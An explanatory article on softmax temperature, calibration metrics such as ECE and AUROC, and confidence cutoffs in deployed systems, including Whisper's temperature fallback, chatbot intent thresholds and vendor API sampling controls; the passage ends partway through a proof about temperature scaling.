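# Softmax temperature and confidence thresholds as measures of uncertainty in deployed language models

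## Softmax, temperature, confidence and calibration

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Because these probabilities are already available, developers use them to handle uncertainty, mostly through temperature and confidence thresholds. Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. When confidence in an answer falls below a set threshold, the system withholds the answer, tries again, or passes the case to a person or another model.

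Softmax temperature and confidence thresholds are older than today's language models. They and most of their vocabulary come from statistics and from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. "Confidence" has several meanings in that literature, and a claim that is true for one meaning can be false for another.

### From logits to probabilities

The raw score that a model gives to a possible next token is a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns a list of them into probabilities. With K options, logits z₁ to z_K and a temperature T, option i gets the probability

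pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the total one. Take three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 (figures rounded):

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At T = 1, the top option is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to 7.4, and doubling the temperature reduces it to its square root, 1.6. The order of the options never changes. As T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1, and as T increases indefinitely, each option's probability approaches one third.

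Temperature can be applied without access to the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T. This is useful because some APIs (the interfaces through which other programs call a model) return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, along with the text.

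Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A softmax probability therefore measures an option only relative to the others on the list, and the calculation does not check whether any of them is correct. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) gives the example of a small network with a four-letter alphabet that is learning to spell "hello". After reading "h", the network gives the letters h, e, l and o the logits 1.0, 2.2, −3.0 and 4.1. The softmax turns these into a probability of 0.84 for "o" and 0.13 for "e", the correct letter.

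### Three uses that share a vocabulary

A sampling temperature is a setting that controls how varied the generated text is. The software divides the logits by it before drawing each token at random. Users or developers adjust it until they like the output, without using labelled data. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of the top option in the table from 0.67 to 0.87, although the model has learned nothing new.

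To fit a temperature, developers run the finished model on a held-out set of questions with known answers. A search routine then finds the single T that makes those answers most probable, by minimising the average of −log p(correct answer). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave this method its current name, temperature scaling. Suppose a model chooses between two options, always with 0.90 confidence, and gets 70% right. The best fit is T ≈ 2.6, which turns every 0.90 into 0.70. The model's choices stay the same because temperature cannot reorder the options. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model makes no mistakes on the labelled set, the fitted T approaches 0 and every confidence approaches 1. That would be correct for a flawless model, but the same result occurs when the labelled set is too small to include any of the model's mistakes.

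With a cutoff τ, the system answers if the confidence score is at least τ and abstains otherwise. The cutoff doesn't change the text or the score. The score can be any number that someone reads as the chance that the answer is right, and the cutoff works the same way wherever the score comes from.

One product can use all three at once, and they interfere with each other. If the system computes confidence after applying the sampling temperature, a cutoff of 0.80 withholds the top answer in the table at T = 1 but releases it at T = 0.5.

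Measured confidence also depends on the choice of score. The model's probability for an answer of several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.60. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which gives 0.95 for the same answer. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the other way round.

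### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

This is a property of groups of answers. Any one answer is simply right or wrong.

There are never enough answers at exactly 0.83 to check the condition directly. The usual way round this is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

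ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Here are 200 invented answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.85 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
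| 0.90 to 1.00 | 80 | 0.97 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.093, or 9.3 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the upper three bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest. Merging the two lowest bins reduces the ECE to 0.083 for the same answers, because their opposite errors partly cancel. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, warns of this sensitivity and uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, whereas Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

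Many widely used models have no published calibration figures to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores in each but no calibration results in any. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included calibration results.

### Telling wrong answers from right ones

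A cutoff needs something else from a confidence score. Wrong answers have to sit below right ones, and error ranking is the term here for how well they do. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a friendlier reading as a bet, the one that *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half:

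AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip. At 1, some cutoff separates right from wrong perfectly. For a sense of scale, Grimbly ran seven open models on school and university questions and found an AUROC of 0.82 in English, against 0.60 on translations of the same questions into African languages.

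A model can be well calibrated and still fail to rank its errors, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The flat model gives every answer 70% confidence. The inflated model is nearly certain of every answer, but slightly less certain of the wrong ones.

| | Flat model | Inflated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
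| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ECE (ten bins of equal width) | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff is useless because every answer scores 0.70. A cutoff of 0.65 passes them all, and one of 0.75 passes none. The inflated model's 0.95 is badly misleading if taken at face value, yet a cutoff of 0.97 releases all 70 right answers and holds back all 30 wrong ones. A developer could use a modest set of labelled examples to find out what 0.95 means in the inflated model, then relabel its scores. The flat model's fault is more serious, because no change to its scores would separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

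The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The flat model has the lower score here, even though the Brier score measures both calibration and separation.

Several papers, including *CALIBER* (2026), use versions of the flat model to warn against trusting ECE alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead consider AUROC less useful than ECE for deployment, because it ignores what the scores mean as probabilities. That seems right when a person reads a percentage on a screen, but wrong for a system that only compares the score with a cutoff, provided someone has set the cutoff using labelled cases of the right kind.

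Two further quantities measure the effect of a cutoff. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. In the 200 invented answers above, a system with no cutoff has full coverage and a risk of 27%. Raising the cutoff to 0.50 gives 90% coverage and 24% risk, 0.75 gives 70% and 19%, and 0.90 gives 40% and 15%. Plotting risk against coverage over all possible cutoffs gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats as the full performance profile of a system that can abstain. The area under that curve (AURC) is another common measure of error ranking. Lower is better, though AURC also depends on the model's overall accuracy. In this example, a developer who set the cutoff at 0.90 expecting an error rate of at most 10% would get 15%, because the scores in the top bin are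 too high.

Even good ranking does not guarantee that the whole system improves. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of passing doubtful cases to another model, distinguishes ranking from "corrective utility", which is whether the action taken on the selected cases improves the final decisions. A fallback model that makes the same mistakes as the first model adds cost without reducing the error rate.

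### Where the tools came from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the first use of temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox in 1958. To test whether a set of probabilities for yes-or-no events was calibrated, Cox fitted the inverse temperature, 1/T, and checked whether it differed from 1. A value above 1 meant that the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough"; a value between 0 and 1 meant that they varied too much, which is overconfidence. Medical researchers still use Cox's test and its variants. However, a model that is overconfident at both ends of the scale and underconfident in the middle can pass the test, according to *COX calibration analysis*, the documentation for the calzone software package.

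The cutoff has a separate origin in pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. Later work, such as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credits Chow with the formulation that assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to declining to answer.

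Temperature became familiar in deep learning as a way to help train a small model to imitate a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it for this purpose. A large model reading a handwritten 2 might give a probability of one in a million to "3" and one in a billion to "7". The difference shows which digit the 2 looks more like, but probabilities this small barely affect the small model's training. At a temperature of 20, which the paper used in one experiment on digits, "3" becomes about half as probable as "2", and "7" about a third as probable as "2", so the small model can learn from both. The flatter distribution is used here for training, not as a measure of the large model's uncertainty.

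In the same year, Karpathy's post helped to popularise temperature as a control on generated text. Karpathy trained a network on Paul Graham's essays and reported that lowering the temperature made it "more confident" and more conservative, while raising it produced more varied text with more spelling mistakes. At a temperature near zero, the network got stuck in an endless loop about startups. Karpathy used "confident" to describe the shape of the distribution and did not suggest that the text had become more accurate.

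In 2017, Guo and colleagues used temperature to calibrate large neural networks, after finding that those of the time were overconfident. They presented the method as the simplest extension of Platt scaling, an older technique that fits a two-parameter curve to a classifier's scores. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, though Cox's test is arguably one.

### Doubt in the question and doubt in the model

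A model asked to name a prime number below ten might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each. Asked what year a certain village got its first post office, it might also give four years a probability of 0.25 each. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, but any answer sampled for the first question will be right, while an answer sampled for the second will be wrong at least three times in four.

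The model spreads probability over several primes because the question has several acceptable answers, and over several years because it doesn't know the right one. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. The usual test is whether more knowledge would reduce the uncertainty. A better-informed model would settle on the right year, but the question about primes would still have several correct answers however much the model was trained. Most accounts also class ambiguous requests as aleatoric. If a user asks when "the war" ended, even a perfect model cannot know which war the user means.

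The distinction matters because ignorance and ambiguity call for different responses. For ignorance, most authors recommend looking something up or handing the case over. For ambiguity, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking the user what they meant. Asking seems better whenever a user is available, since one short question may resolve the ambiguity.

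In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that aleatoric uncertainty, usually defined as irreducible, often becomes reducible in a conversation because the model can ask questions. They also show that experts' definitions conflict. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so methods meant to separate the two mostly measured the same thing.

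The difference has practical effects even if nobody can separate the two exactly. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty work well on questions with one answer but perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that error predictors did better when given information about whether a question was ambiguous, for every model and dataset in the study.

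A measure of a model's own reliability would therefore have to meet several requirements. It should measure confidence in the answer, so that four acceptable primes count together as near-certainty instead of as four weak guesses. It should score right answers above wrong ones. If it is read as a percentage, it should match how often the answers are correct on the questions the deployed system receives, which may differ from the labelled set used to tune it. If the system can respond in more than one way, the measure should distinguish a vague question from a missing fact. It should also stay the same when a developer changes a setting that leaves the answer unchanged. The probability of the top option in the first table fails this last requirement, rising from 0.51 to 0.87 as the temperature falls from 2 to 0.5.

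## How deployed systems use temperature and confidence cutoffs

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, combines a temperature and several cutoffs in a single loop. Its code is public, so anyone can see what happens to a stretch of audio when a score is too low. Vendors of commercial products usually publish only a default cutoff, a sentence or two on what the score means, and what the product does with cases below the cutoff.

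### Whisper's fallback, step by step

Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply, except that it predicts each token from the audio as well as from the text so far. It works through a long recording in windows of up to 30 seconds. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, set out the rules for each window, and the released code fills in the details:

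1. The program decodes the window at temperature 0. It uses a beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial transcripts as it goes along.
2. It computes three scores: the average log-probability of the tokens, the compression ratio (the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip), and the probability that the model gave to a special "no speech" token.
3. If the average log-probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, the attempt fails. The program tries again at temperature 0.2, now drawing tokens at random, and goes up in steps of 0.2 until an attempt passes or it reaches 1.0.
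4. If the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is also below −1, the program treats the window as silence, stops retrying and writes nothing.
5. If all six attempts fail, the program keeps the last one, made at temperature 1.0.

Whisper therefore abstains only on silence. Text that failed at every temperature still goes into the transcript, alongside text that passed the first time. Users can still check the scores. The sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for the hosted version, lists a temperature, an average log-probability and a compression ratio for the segment.

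An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The sample sentence on OpenAI's page, about a beach on a hot summer day, averages −0.286, or about 0.75 per token, well above the −1 cutoff.

Because the check uses an average, it can miss isolated errors. Suppose a transcript has 20 tokens, 18 with a probability of 0.95 and two with a probability of 0.01. The average log-probability is −0.51, equivalent to a probability of 0.60 per token, so the transcript passes, even if the two low-probability tokens are a patient's name and the dose of a drug. The transcript would fail only if at least five of the 20 tokens had a probability of 0.01.

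The compression ratio check catches a different fault, in which Whisper sometimes writes the same phrase over and over. Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so the text can have a high average log-probability and still be useless. Repetitive text compresses well, and a ratio above 2.4 means gzip has shrunk it to less than 42% of its original size. An earlier version of the code let some of these loops through. It stopped retrying whenever the no-speech probability was above 0.6, even if the attempt had failed for repetition, and then kept the text because the log-probability was too high for silence. A correction recorded in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* made the program count a window as silent only if the log-probability check had failed.

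Raising the temperature is a reasonable way to get out of a loop, because random draws break up the repetition. It makes less sense as a response to a low average log-probability. Whisper computes the average from the logits before dividing them by the temperature, so a higher temperature doesn't inflate the score. But it does make the program draw improbable tokens more often, so many second attempts probably score lower than the first. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, quotes Whisper's creators as saying that text from these retries is less likely to be in a loop but "also less likely to be correct". As a precaution, the program doesn't use text generated at a temperature above 0.5 as context for the next window.

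Evidence on the temperature fallback is mixed. Radford and colleagues measured the word error rate on seven sets of long recordings, adding one rule at a time. Beam search lowered the average from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding the temperature fallback did not change the average or the figure for any of the seven sets. The paper's text describes every addition as reducing errors overall, but these figures show no reduction from the fallback. The fallback may rarely have been triggered once beam search was on, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. Adding the silence rule, which uses the same log-probability cutoff, lowered the average to 10.2%.

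GDELT got a very different result when it tested Whisper on a news broadcast. Turning off the fallback made the output the same from run to run, but repeated text replaced more than half the broadcast. The fallback seems to help little on most recordings but a great deal on those that trigger repetition loops.

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke, and its three scores are poor at detecting these hallucinations. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier to detect them from the scores. Unlike Whisper's fixed cutoffs, the classifier could learn how to weigh the scores, but it reached an F1 score of only 23.6%. A detector would get about the same result if it found 24% of the hallucinations and 24% of its alarms were right. The scores did not separate hallucinations from the general effects of bad audio. Radford and colleagues described their own cutoff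 rules as a "workaround" for the model's noisy predictions.

### Default cutoffs in chatbots

Many customer-service chatbots sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. A classifier scores the intents, and the bot gives a stock response if the best score is too low. AWS lists a cutoff for its chatbot service, Lex, and Google Cloud lists one for Dialogflow CX. LivePerson's *Model performance* and NICE's *Fallback and Safety Nets* also give cutoffs. A configuration file in the Automotive Grade Linux code repository preserves the automatically generated defaults for Rasa, a toolkit that developers run themselves.

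| System | What the score rates | Cutoff | Below the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Lex | Match between message and intent | 0.4 | Fallback intent, document search or both |
| Dialogflow CX | Match between message and intent | 0.3 | "No match" event |
| Rasa | Each intent's share of a softmax | 0.3, plus a minimum gap of 0.1 between the top two | Fallback intent, for example a request to rephrase |
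| LivePerson | Likelihood of the intent | 0.6 | Message labelled "Undefined" |
| NICE CXone | The bot's choice of next action | 0.4 | Fallback response |

Confidence scores from different systems are on different scales. Rasa runs a softmax over the intents, so their scores add up to one. In a bot with three intents, the top score is always at least 0.33, so it never falls below the default cutoff of 0.3, however strange the message. With 30 intents, the top score can be as low as 0.03, so it can fall below the cutoff. In an example from AWS, Lex gives one intent 0.75 and another 0.72, so its scores don't have to add up to one.

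AWS uses that example to show how a developer can handle a close call. If the customer has both a credit card and a checking account, the bot asks which one the question is about. If the customer has only one account, the bot gives its balance. Rasa's second cutoff also detects close calls, but both of its cutoffs lead to the same fallback intent, so the bot no longer distinguishes an ambiguous message from an unfamiliar one. Genesys, which makes contact-centre software, describes two cutoffs that lead to different responses. If the bot's confidence falls between them, it asks the user to confirm its best guess, and if it falls below the lower one, it asks the user to rephrase.

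The vendors are fairly open that the scores are not probabilities of being right. Rasa's older page *Confidence and Fallback Intents* describes the score as a rough measure of how similar the message is to the training data. At the time, one of Rasa's two standard set-ups usually gave very low scores and the other very high ones, so a cutoff that suited the first would have been nearly useless with the second. Genesys also warns about moving a cutoff between classifiers. LivePerson tells customers not to judge a model's performance by its confidence scores.

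AWS's *nluIntentConfidence* describes the Lex score as relative, not absolute, and adds that it may change as AWS improves Lex. The same cutoff may therefore let through different messages after an update, even if the developer hasn't changed the bot. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* explains that Lex can now also use large language models to classify messages. According to AWS, the response format has a field that shows whether Lex or Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts those models, interpreted the message. Anyone who applies one cutoff to both should first check that a score of 0.4 means the same thing from each.

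A developer who sets the Dialogflow CX cutoff to 0.0, presumably to turn it off, gets the default of 0.3 instead. Rasa's documentation gives three different accounts of the fallback intent's confidence score. It equals the cutoff according to one line, 1.0 according to another, and one minus the score of the best real intent in the sample output. None of these is the probability that falling back was the correct decision.

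Rasa sensibly advises choosing a cutoff by running the classifier on a test set and comparing the scores of right and wrong predictions. This comparison checks how well the scores rank right predictions above wrong ones.

### Document extraction and grounding checks

Microsoft makes a stronger claim for its Document Intelligence service, which pulls fields such as totals and dates out of invoices and forms. *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains that a field score of 0.95 means the prediction is likely to be right 19 times out of 20, which is a claim of calibration. Microsoft suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or send it to a person, and leaves the cutoff to the customer.

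Each document comes back with several confidence scores, so the customer has to know which one to use. For models that customers train on their own forms, Microsoft describes the field score as confidence in the value's position on the page, while a separate word score rates the transcription. An invoice total could therefore have a high field score because the model found the right box, even though it misread a digit. Microsoft advises combining the two scores. Starting with a November 2024 API version, the field score for these models includes the word scores.

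In tables, rows and cells have their own confidence scores. A cell can score high in a low-scoring row because the row score reflects whether the whole row is right. Empty cells are scored too, and if a field was mostly blank in the training documents, the model can return a blank with high confidence. This is useful when the field really is blank, but it also means that a cutoff can accept a blank as readily as a value.

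Microsoft also estimates the accuracy of some custom models during training by predicting labelled values from different combinations of the training documents. It recommends aiming for at least 80%, and close to 100% for financial or medical records. The newer neural and generative custom models don't come with this estimate, so their users have only the confidence scores unless they test the model themselves.

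A grounding check scores whether a set of source texts supports an answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer and a list of reference texts, called facts, and returns a support score from 0 to 1. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) A claim counts as grounded only if the facts support all of it.

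Google Cloud's service applies a cutoff, 0.6 by default, to pairs of claims and facts to determine which facts to cite for which claims. A higher cutoff gives fewer and stronger citations. A developer who wants to withhold poorly supported answers has to set a separate cutoff on the support score. Even an answer with a perfect support score can be wrong if its source is wrong, for example if it repeats last year's refund policy from an outdated company handbook.

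Developers use cutoffs in the same way to decide which posts a moderation system removes and when a cheap model passes a question to a more expensive one.

### What the model APIs expose

Whisper's loop works only if the program can change the temperature and read log-probabilities. Developers can no longer rely on being able to do either with many of the leading language models.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reject requests that set a temperature or ask for log-probabilities. Some versions of GPT-5 accept both, but only with reasoning turned off. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced other controls, including a verbosity setting and a "minimal" level of reasoning effort. In OpenAI's demonstration of the verbosity setting, a request for a poem about a boy and his first dog used 560 tokens on low and 1,288 on high. OpenAI recommends minimal reasoning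 for quick jobs such as extraction and simple classification. A probability for each label would be most useful to a system with a cutoff in those same jobs, but neither control provides one.

Anthropic has restricted its sampling controls. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it let developers set either temperature or top_p, but not both. Top_p limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic has returned an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens). Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have the same restriction.

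Anthropic's migration guide recommends steering the model with prompts instead. The closest it comes to giving a reason is noting that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. That is a fair warning to anyone who relied on temperature 0 for reproducibility, but it doesn't explain why the other values were removed.

The main control on the newer Claude models is effort. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model always reasons and that the effort setting controls how deeply, along with speed and cost. The setting gives developers no score to compare with a cutoff. Anthropic also offers an automatic handover to another model when a request is refused, for instance by a safety classifier, but not when there is doubt about whether an answer is right.

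Some developers who set the temperature to 0 may not notice that the setting has stopped working. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, lists temperature as "ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5. A program that sends the setting directly to Anthropic stops with an error, but the same program keeps running if it goes through OpenRouter.

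Google kept the temperature setting in Gemini 3 but advised developers to leave it at the default of 1.0, saying that lower values could cause looping or worse results, especially on difficult mathematics and reasoning. Whisper also loops at low temperatures, and its retries mainly help with that problem.

### What developers can use instead

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer. Of the substitutes for token probabilities, this one needs the least computation because it adds only a few tokens, and it works with any model that can follow the instruction. The stated percentage may not match the model's token probabilities, but a developer with labelled examples can fit a temperature T and use it to rescale the percentage, by converting it to odds and raising the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a stated confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes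 81% (odds of about 4.4 to 1).

Developers can also ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. This only works if the answers can vary between runs. Default sampling normally provides some variation, but a developer who can't change the temperature can't adjust how much. The method also needs many calls to give a precise estimate. If seven answers out of ten agree, the estimate is 70% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish from 85%. Getting the standard error below five points takes nearly 100 calls. If the answers are free text, a person or program must also decide which ones mean the same thing.

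A developer can also have a separate model score the answer. Google's grounding check does this, and a common alternative is to give another language model a marking scheme. The scorer doesn't need the first model's logits, so it works with any API. But its score, like any other, may be badly calibrated, and the scorer may miss the same errors as the first model.

Open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves, still provide everything that Whisper's loop uses. The developer can read every logit, choose any sampling temperature and fit a separate temperature for calibration. However, the developer has to run the model and may have to accept a weaker one. An open model's log-probabilities also can't replace those of a closed model, because they measure how likely a piece of text is under the open model, even if the closed model wrote it.

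Documentation is good evidence of which of these signals a developer can get and where the vendor has set the default, but checking whether a score is accurate requires labelled cases. For example, a customer can easily test Microsoft's figure of 19 correct out of 20. Out of 400 extracted fields with scores close to 0.95, about 20 should be wrong. If 35 are wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the scores are probably too high for that customer's documents.

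## What changing the temperature can and cannot do

A customer who finds that scores near 0.95 are too high can use the same labelled cases to fit a temperature. Mattei and Loureiro set out most of the mathematics of this correction. Their results are clear-cut for a single choice from a fixed list of options, but some fail when a system compares different questions or writes more than one token.

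### Fitting a temperature

The fitted temperature minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average loss over the labelled questions. The loss on a question is −log p(correct option), which grows without limit as the probability of the correct option approaches 0.

The algebra is easier with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. For question i, let cᵢ be the logit of the correct option. Let mᵢ(β) be the average of all the logits for that question, weighted by the probabilities at that temperature. The slope of the cross-entropy L is then

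dL/dβ = average over all questions of [mᵢ(β) − cᵢ]

The slope changes at a rate equal to the average variance of the logits, computed with the same weights. A variance is never negative, so L is convex (bowl-shaped), and a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best temperature. Guo and colleagues found that ten steps were enough and took a fraction of a second.

At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero. Mattei and Loureiro show that the observed loss there equals the expected loss, meaning the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were accurate. Take again the model that chooses between two options, always with 0.90 confidence, and gets 70% right:

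| Temperature | Confidence | Expected loss | Observed loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.765 |
| T = 2 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.617 |
| T = 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| T = 4 | 0.63 | 0.657 | 0.621 |

At T = 1, the model's loss is more than twice what its own probabilities imply, so the model is overconfident. At T = 2.6, the observed and implied losses are equal, and the observed loss is at its lowest.

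T can also be tuned to targets other than cross-entropy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, chose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. Across eight image classifiers, their temperatures differed by at most 0.14 from those that minimised cross-entropy. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) instead minimised ECE, which makes the chosen T depend on the bins. It arrived at T = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on two-option questions about latitude. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge that tuning T cannot achieve calibration at every confidence level, so they aimed for calibration on average.

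The slope formula also explains why the fitted temperature goes to zero when the model makes no mistakes on the labelled set. The correct option then has the highest logit in every question. A weighted average of logits cannot exceed the highest one, so the slope is negative at every β (unless all the options tie) and the loss keeps falling as β grows. This can easily happen by chance on a small set. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 questions.

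Guo and colleagues describe the same pressure during training. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further by becoming more confident. This helps explain why a model trained with cross-entropy may still need a correction fitted with cross-entropy on examples it was not trained on.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident. This also means it can't correct an underconfident model. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses Laplace smoothing, a standard way to keep estimates from small samples away from the extremes.

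The fitted temperature can also keep rising instead of settling on a value. When a confidence score covers only two outcomes, right or wrong, raising T lowers a confidence of 0.90 towards 0.50 but never below it. If a model gives 0.90 and is right 30% of the time, no temperature can correct its confidence, and the fitted T rises until the search reaches its limit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this result for the stated confidence of a one-billion-parameter model. The three models in that test had median stated confidences of 0.90 to 0.95 and accuracies between 27% and 78%.

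### What happens within one question

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the average of −log p over the options, weighted by each option's probability p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and K options have a maximum entropy of log K, reached when they are equally probable. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 nats at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, and the maximum is 1.10.

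For a single choice, a higher temperature always gives a higher entropy, unless all the options tie. Mattei and Loureiro prove this in one line:

dH/dβ = −β × (variance of the logits)

The right-hand side is never positive, so entropy decreases with β and increases with T. They also cite an older, stronger result that the combined probability of the top m options falls or stays the same as T rises, for every m. Almost any sensible measure of spread will therefore change in the same direction as entropy.

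Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by changing the temperature is the closest to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36 nats. Setting T ≈ 2.7 raises the entropy to 0.90 nats and changes the probabilities to 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. This changes the amount of uncertainty in the model's output but adds no information about the question.

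The effect of temperature on averages over many questions is less predictable. Suppose a spam filter gives five messages in six a 60% chance of being spam and the sixth a 0.1% chance, so that the predicted share of spam is half. At T = 2, those chances become 55% and 3%. Both are closer to 50%, but the predicted share of spam moves further from it, to 46%. Mattei and Loureiro warn of this effect on class proportions, which would matter to anyone who adds up the probabilities to forecast a workload.

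Temperature cannot reorder the options, so fitting it never corrects a wrong top answer. A system that samples its answers will pick the top option more often at a low temperature, which helps on questions where that option is right and hurts on the others.

Other corrections can change the answer. A linear correction replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K table of weights and b is a list of offsets. With two options at 0.55 and 0.45, subtracting 0.4 from the first logit is enough to reverse them. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top option. The argument is short:

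1. Suppose a linear correction always leaves the same option, or the same set of tied options, on top.
2. Give it logits that are all zero. Every option ties, and the output is simply b, so all the offsets must be equal.
3. Give it other ties, such as two or three logits of 1 and the rest 0. To preserve all of them, each logit must affect every other option equally, and its own option by an extra amount β that is the same for all.
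4. The new logits are therefore β times the old ones plus a constant shared by all the options. Softmax ignores a shared constant, which leaves a temperature of 1/β.

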